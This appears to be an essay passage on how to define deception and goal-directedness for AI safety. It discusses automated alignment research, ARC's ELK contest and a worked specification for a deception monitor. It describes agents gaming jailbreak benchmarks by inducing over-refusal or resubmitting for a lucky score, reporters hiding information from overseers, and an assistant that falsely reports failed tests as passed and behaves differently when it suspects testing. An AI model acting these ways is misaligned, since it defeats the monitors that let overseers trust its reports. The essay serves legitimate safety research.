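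Scores differed more from the target when the agents had only one benchmark to optimize for. In a test on prompt injection, where a model wrongly obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the winning method closed 71% of the performance gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. On some jailbreak benchmarks, agents found they could raise the score by making the model refuse harmless requests too, and a separate check had to exclude those methods.

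A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as attempts to cheat, 26 of them because an agent had resubmitted the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result.

None of these tests could show whether the benchmark's definition of deception was good. The study describes deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. The auditors' instructions were to invent new situations that provoke the behaviour the benchmarks measure. The audits therefore tested whether the improvement carried over to new situations, but they relied on the same idea of deception. A model that learned to mislead people with true statements, as Mary did, would not score any lower on MASK.

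Chen and colleagues consider this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark, rather than a fallible human, decides whether a method works. The scoring is objective, but fallible humans chose what the benchmark measures. If they left out a kind of deception, the agents have no reason to reduce it, however well they search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are only proxies and that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

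## How can a task be checkable and still leave the answer open?

The agents that trained Gemma to be less deceptive had to accept MASK's idea of deception. For agents to search for the definition itself, someone has to give them conditions that rule out bad definitions without requiring a particular one. Researchers disagree even about where such conditions should come from.

### Intuitions, arguments or traits

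Adam Shimi, one of the reviewers behind the five tests for goal-directedness, wanted to know whether certain arguments about AI risk hold up. In one well-known argument, Steve Omohundro concludes that AI systems with almost any goal will try to improve themselves, since this would help them reach it. Shimi planned to make precise what people mean by "goal-directed" and also to identify whatever property the arguments rely on.

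Shimi gave up on the arguments because they yielded so little. Omohundro assumes that a goal-directed system does what clearly helps it reach its goal, which is just the ordinary idea Shimi was trying to make precise. Shimi therefore proposed testing a definition against intuitions about goal-directedness first, and only then asking whether it makes the arguments work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, worried that the test against intuitions could eliminate a definition that works well in the arguments. He would use intuitions to guide the search but not to reject the result. He asked only for a definition on which the standard arguments make sense, and thought that if none exists, the arguments are wrong. Shimi replied that it is extremely hard to show that no definition would work, so he preferred to bet that if the arguments fail for concepts close to the ordinary one,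 they fail in general. Kokotajlo thought it would be stronger evidence if someone tried hard to make the arguments work and couldn't. In practice their positions were close, since Shimi was willing to overrule some intuitions.

Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, doubted that agency has a single formal definition, any more than tables or democracy do. He would treat it as a loose cluster of traits, such as making long-term plans, and ask which are useful to include and how they interact. For safety work, he would look for traits that make a system much more dangerous but add little to its abilities, because developers could try to train systems without them.

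Each starting point biases the resulting definition. Intuitions come mostly from familiar cases such as cats and mice, so they lead us toward definitions that suit animals, and they may be a poor guide to software that runs as thousands of copies.

Starting from the arguments can produce a definition that assumes the conclusion. Suppose someone argues that advanced AI will be goal-directed and that goal-directed systems resist being shut down. If "goal-directed" means maximising some utility function, the first premise is trivially true, but the second is false, because a stone also maximises some utility function and doesn't resist shutdown. If it means being disposed to resist shutdown, the second premise is trivially true, and the argument depends entirely on the first. Anyone who poses the problem in Kokotajlo's way should ask for separate evidence for each premise, using the same definition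 in both.

A definition that lists a cluster of traits can hardly fail, because its author can always add or drop a trait. It becomes testable if the author has to state in advance what each trait predicts. For example, the author might predict that systems that plan further ahead will more often acquire resources they don't need yet.

In an interview, the philosopher Jonathan Livengood described how Halpern works on concepts like causation. Halpern goes through the traditional puzzles and formalises a core idea, but before using it he wants to know what problem it is for. The problem may require changes that look odd in ordinary language, and it also determines what counts as a right or wrong answer. Shimi took this as support for finding a core concept first and adapting it afterwards. It supports Kokotajlo at least as much, since on this account the final answer depends on the problem.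 David Chalmers, in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, compares such work to software engineering, where people design a program, implement it, evaluate it, repair it and repeat the process. Programmers also need to know what a program is for before they can evaluate it.

### A contest with published counterexamples

In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for progress on a problem it couldn't solve, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The aim of ELK is to train an AI model to answer simple questions honestly whenever it knows the answer. Entrants submitted training methods, which ARC tested the way Socrates tested Meno's definitions, by looking for counterexamples.

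In ARC's standard example, a camera films a diamond in a vault. One model predicts what the camera will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. If a thief steals the diamond and places a screen showing a film of it in front of the camera, the predictor may represent the theft even though nobody watching the video would notice it. Training rewards the reporter for answers that people consider correct, so it could learn either to report what is true or to predict what people would believe after watching the video. Both strategies get the same reward as long as people only grade questions they can answer correctly.

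According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had described so far. The announcement summarised these as nine features of a difficult world. For example, working out the truth may take far more computation than predicting what people will believe, and further observation after a theft may never reveal that anything is wrong. Entrants could also argue that some of the features were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

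An entry could win a prize without solving the whole problem. It earned $5,000 if ARC would need a new counterexample to defeat it, and $50,000 if ARC had not considered it before and found it promising enough, or if breaking it took a new idea. After ARC posted a new counterexample in the comments, later entries had to survive it too. ARC could therefore check partial progress even though nobody knew what a solution would look like. The counterexamples described difficulties without prescribing a way to overcome them. ARC did steer entrants a little by telling them that better training data alone would probably not be enough, and that it would hold entries relying only on better data to a higher standard.

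The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* records $70,000 in awards for the first 30 proposals. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No entry won the $50,000 prize.

One popular idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary. The video looks the same whether the diamond is in the vault or only shown on the thief's screen, so a reporter that predicts people's beliefs gives the same answer in both situations, while a truthful reporter gives different answers. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that people would find consistent with the video, so its answers would vary without being true. ARC thought its list already covered this trick, so the best entries of this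 kind got only honourable mentions.

It was often hard to decide whether a counterexample was new. Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI system. Such a reporter could pass hidden information to that system through its choice of words. ARC considered this possible in practically any world, so it didn't count the possibility as a new assumption. Other entrants prevented this by restricting the wording and requiring the answers to be consistent. To defeat their proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. ARC counted that as a substantial new assumption and paid prizes. For another group of entries, the counterexample had the same structure as a listed one but wasn't identical, and ARC found it unclear whether they deserved a prize.

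The organisers later admitted that they had made many judgement calls and applied slightly inconsistent standards across the two halves of the contest. They had also underestimated how similar the proposals would be, since most explored approaches ARC had already considered. A published list evidently helps people avoid known failures, but it doesn't ensure that they try new approaches. After the contest Mark Xu, one of the organisers, thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of solving the problem in the worst case. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the Gemma experiments, still named the problem as a task that is hard to supervise.

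### A stated use

Someone who poses a definition problem can publish counterexamples. The simplest addition is to state what the definition is for and test whether a proposed definition serves that purpose.

Suppose an AI assistant falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible explanations. The assistant may lack information and produce something plausible, it may agree with the user because training rewarded agreement, or it may be trying to keep the user engaged. The paper defines deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs, so the explanation doesn't affect whether the behaviour counts. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts Apollo Research's definition, under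 which only the attempt to keep the user engaged would clearly count. It excludes agreeing to please the user because developers can measure that from behaviour and train it away, whereas a strategically deceptive system may work against the measurement. A team looking for scheming has reason to prefer this narrower definition, while a company that wants to protect customers has reason to prefer the broader one.

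The ideal test of a definition is whether a monitor that uses it catches real deception. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, alignment researchers can't observe in advance whether a deployed model will misbehave, so they have to rely on proxies. One proxy is to give several strangers the definition and only the information the monitor would have, and see whether their verdicts agree. A definition that depends on an assistant's secret motives will do badly on this test.

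Even a useless definition can produce agreement, though. Everyone who applies "A reply is deceptive if it has more than 200 words" will agree. People may also agree when they apply "A reply is deceptive if a careful reviewer would call it that", because they already know the concept and don't need the definition. A program can search for forbidden words such as "mislead", but a person has to catch this subtler circularity.

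### Held-out cases

A definition that fits the published cases may fail on others, so a poser can withhold some cases for testing. Suppose a definition misclassifies one case in ten. The probability that it gets 30 random held-out cases right is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But if an agent submits 20 definitions like this and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 58%. The poser therefore has to limit the number of submissions or use fresh cases for the final test.

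The choice of cases matters even more. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks related to deception and found that all test for false content, but only 18% test for omissions and three touch on true statements that mislead. A held-out set drawn from these benchmarks would consist largely of falsehoods, so a definition of deception that covered only falsehoods could score very well.

The right verdict can also be unclear. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. They compare some AI systems to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it is probably just following a habit. A model trained to give wrong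 answers to anyone called Alice may also be following a habit.

In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, all except Gemma rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than real prompts. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After reading that it was Qwen, another company's model, Gemini was very hard to convince otherwise, so it may not have been lying when it said it was Qwen.

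In a stranger case, a user asked Gemma 3 a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a one-letter answer and said that the right one would help him build a biological weapon. The model often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt his plan. It gave a false answer on purpose, but it would be odd to call this deception when it told the user straight away.

Cases that the judges disagree on shouldn't be in the held-out set. They are more useful as public cases marked "either verdict", because a definition that gives no verdict on them is too vague to use.

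### Limits on length and exceptions

Drucker and Mahowald suspect that the definitions in the Counterexample Game grew so long because models treat length as a sign of quality, and they suggest correcting for this. A word limit is a crude correction, but a program can enforce it.

An agent could get around the limit by calling a reply deceptive if it is "D-distorting" and explaining that term on a separate page, so the limit has to cover the explanations of all special terms. The agent could also save words with a vague term like "inappropriately". The test with strangers should expose this, since they will probably disagree about what is inappropriate.

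A ban on exceptions is harder to enforce, because an exception can be written without the word "unless". One check is to delete each clause in turn and see which verdicts change. A clause that affects only one case out of a hundred was probably written for that case. But it might cover a rare but dangerous kind of deception, so a person should look at the clause before rejecting the definition.

### A paid adversary

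Held-out cases are the same for every definition, but an adversary can look for the weak points of a particular one. The poser can reward a person or a model for each valid counterexample, but deciding which ones are valid is difficult. If Opus were the judge, for example, many of the rewarded counterexamples would be cases that people reject.

The adversary could also learn what persuades the judge. Drucker and Mahowald noticed that Opus nearly always quoted particular clauses of a definition and suggested refinements, while people tended to give short verdicts such as "classic!" Their raters judged the case and the definition together. A poser could keep skillful argument from helping the adversary by asking one group whether the case is deception, without showing them the definition, and asking another group to apply the definition literally. The counterexample is valid if members of the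 first group largely agree with each other and the second group reaches a different verdict.

Rewarding each counterexample also encourages trivial ones. One model offered a bread bowl as a counterexample to a definition of "sandwich". In the Counterexample Game, raters scored each counterexample's importance from 1 to 5, and the consensus of the human scores correlated with Opus's at 0.59. That correlation is high enough for Opus's scores to help decide which counterexamples to reward, but a person should check any counterexample that would defeat a definition on its own.

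### Required theorems

The poser can require proofs that a formal definition has certain consequences. A proof assistant can check the proofs, but *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) warns that a submission can make a theorem empty if it can change a definition the theorem uses. In that paper's benchmark, the researchers prevented this by fixing the answer beforehand or by stating the mathematical constraints it had to satisfy. They dropped problems where this would have removed the mathematical question.

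That remedy isn't available when the definition is what people are looking for. Suppose the task is to prove that an assistant who always reports everything it knows never deceives. An agent could define deception as something that never happens and finish the proof in one line. The Liquid Tensor team's precaution works here too, so whoever poses the problem should also require a proof that a particular liar does deceive.

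AI agents also weaken definitions without apparent intent. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes agents translating textbook material into Lean. Their definitions often became so loose that they admitted unintended objects, and later results became trivial to prove but no longer matched the textbook. Another agent inherited a faulty definition, repeatedly failed to prove a theorem that depended on it, and couldn't tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents in this position tended to work around the fault, and human experts often had to rewrite the statement and have the later proofs redone. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence against a definition until someone has looked at why it failed.

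### Comparing independent definitions

The poser can also ask several teams to write definitions independently and have a program compare the results of applying them to many cases. If two definitions agree on 950 of 1,000 cases, the judges need to look at only the other 50 to find out which one is right more often.

Agreement between the teams may mean little, especially if they are instances of one model. Church's and Turing's agreement meant more because they started from very different places. Whoever poses the problem could give the teams different starting points too, such as court cases about fraud for one, research on animal behaviour for another and an assistant's actual logs for a third. The teams shouldn't get a reward for agreeing, or they will try to guess the most obvious answer.

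### Permission to answer "none"

An agent told to produce a definition will usually produce one even if the conditions contradict each other. Whoever poses the problem should therefore also accept a well-supported answer that no single definition meets them all, as ARC accepted arguments that its nine features couldn't all hold. This option would attract lazy answers unless it had its own standard of proof.

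An acceptable proof that no definition satisfies the conditions could derive a contradiction from them, as Kleinberg did for clustering. It could also give two cases that need different verdicts even though the permitted information is the same in both, like the antidote and the match in the debate about causation. Rajcic and Søgaard's cases against measures of goal-directedness would not qualify, because they don't show that no measure can satisfy a given list of conditions. Someone who prefers a cluster of traits, as Ngo does, should have to define each trait separately and submit each definition to its own tests.

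### An illustration: deception by an AI assistant

The following specification is an illustration of how these devices might fit together. The task is to define deception for monitoring an AI assistant.

- Use: a company's assistant writes and tests software for a supervisor. A monitor will flag deceptive replies for a person to review. A needless review costs ten minutes, and a missed deception may put faulty software into use.
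- Information: the monitor can read the conversation and the assistant's records, which contain everything the assistant has read or written during the task. It can also rerun the assistant in altered versions of the situation.
- Wording: the definition may have up to 120 words, including explanations of special terms. It may not use words like "mislead", "lie" or "honest", and it may refer to the assistant's beliefs or intentions only if it explains how to establish them from the permitted information.
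- Public cases: the definition must give the required verdicts on the eight cases in the table below. Deleting any condition must change at least one of these verdicts. The definition must also give a verdict, whichever it is, on the model that gives Alice wrong answers and on the one that says it is Qwen.
- Theorems: the author must write a simple formal model and prove two things in it. An assistant that always states everything its records show about the tests never deceives. An assistant that reports failed tests as passed when, and only when, this gets the software released does deceive.
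- Held-out cases: three people who have seen no submissions write ten cases each of false statements, silences, misleading truths and innocent replies that look suspicious. They label the cases separately and discard any on which they disagree. The definition must get 90% of the rest right, and each author has two attempts.
- Adversary: for one week, an adversary earns money for valid counterexamples, with separate groups judging the case and applying the definition. A counterexample that the judges consider important defeats the definition.
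- Comparison: a second team writes a definition independently, and the judges examine the cases on which the two differ.
- Negative answer: instead of a definition, an author may submit a proof that the conditions conflict, or two cases that the monitor's information can't tell apart but that the judges label differently.

A weak definition is "A reply is deceptive if it contains a statement that the assistant's records contradict." A better one has two conditions:

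1. A reader who knows the conversation but not the assistant's records would, after the reply, believe something relevant to the supervisor's task that the records show to be false.
2. The assistant gives such replies less often when someone tells it that nothing depends on what the supervisor believes.

In the first four public cases, the assistant has seen tests fail, and it would admit this if nothing depended on the supervisor's belief.

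| Public case | Required | Weak | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports that the tests passed | yes | yes | yes |
| It reports this, but the supervisor doesn't believe it | yes | yes | yes |
| It skips the failing tests and says truthfully that every test in its last run passed | yes | no | yes |
| The supervisor mentions that the tests passed, and it replies only that the release notes are ready | yes | no | yes |
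| A faulty test program prints "passed", and the assistant repeats this | no | no | no |
| It overlooks one failure in a long log and reports a pass | no | yes | no |
| Playing a crooked car dealer in an exercise, it denies a crash mentioned in its notes | no | yes | no |
| It writes an accurate report, but a longer and politer one when it needs approval | no | no | no |

The weak definition gets four of the eight cases right. The better one gets all eight, but that proves little, since its author could see the cases while writing it. Both of its conditions are necessary. Without the condition about readers, it would wrongly count the politer report as deceptive. Without the condition about what depends on the supervisor's belief, it would wrongly count the overlooked failure as deceptive.

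Both theorems can be proved under either definition, at least in a model whose readers believe whatever the assistant states. The theorems rule out the definition under which nothing is deceptive. On the held-out cases, the weak definition would miss all the silences and misleading truths, so it could get at most about half right. If the held-out set had contained only false statements and innocent replies, the weak definition might have passed.

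No step is entirely mechanical:

| Step | What a machine can do | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | count words and search for forbidden ones | spotting disguised synonyms |
| Public cases | rerun the assistant and compare verdicts | choosing the required verdicts and deciding what a reader would believe |
| Theorems | check the proofs | whether the formal model matches the words |
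| Held-out cases | keep them secret and count errors | writing and labelling them, and applying the definition |
| Adversary | compare the two groups' answers | both groups' answers, and how much a case matters |
| Comparison | find cases where the definitions differ | deciding those cases |
| Negative answer | check a formal proof of conflict | whether two cases really need different verdicts |

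A program could apply the weak definition with almost no human help, by checking each statement against the records. The better definition requires someone to estimate what a reader would believe, and this greater reliance on judgement is part of why it is more accurate.

The adversary might find a case where the assistant reports failed tests as passed to get the software released. When someone tells it that nothing depends on the report, it suspects it is being tested and gives the same false report. The better definition doesn't count this as deception, but the judges almost certainly would. This fault is serious because the most capable deceivers are the most likely to escape the definition. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that questioning may not work on a model that is keeping up a lie.

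The author could amend the condition so that it applies when the assistant believes that nothing depends on the report. This handles the counterexample, but the specification would then require the definition to give the monitor a way to find out what the assistant believes. The author could instead delete the condition. The definition would then catch the suspicious assistant but wrongly flag the one that overlooked a failure in a long log.

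Given the stated costs, the company might not mind spending ten minutes on an honest oversight. It could change the required verdict for that case to "either", and the definition without the second condition would then pass all the public cases. This change would be reasonable as long as the company applied it to every submission and retested them on fresh held-out cases. Otherwise the company would just be adjusting the test to suit a definition it already liked.
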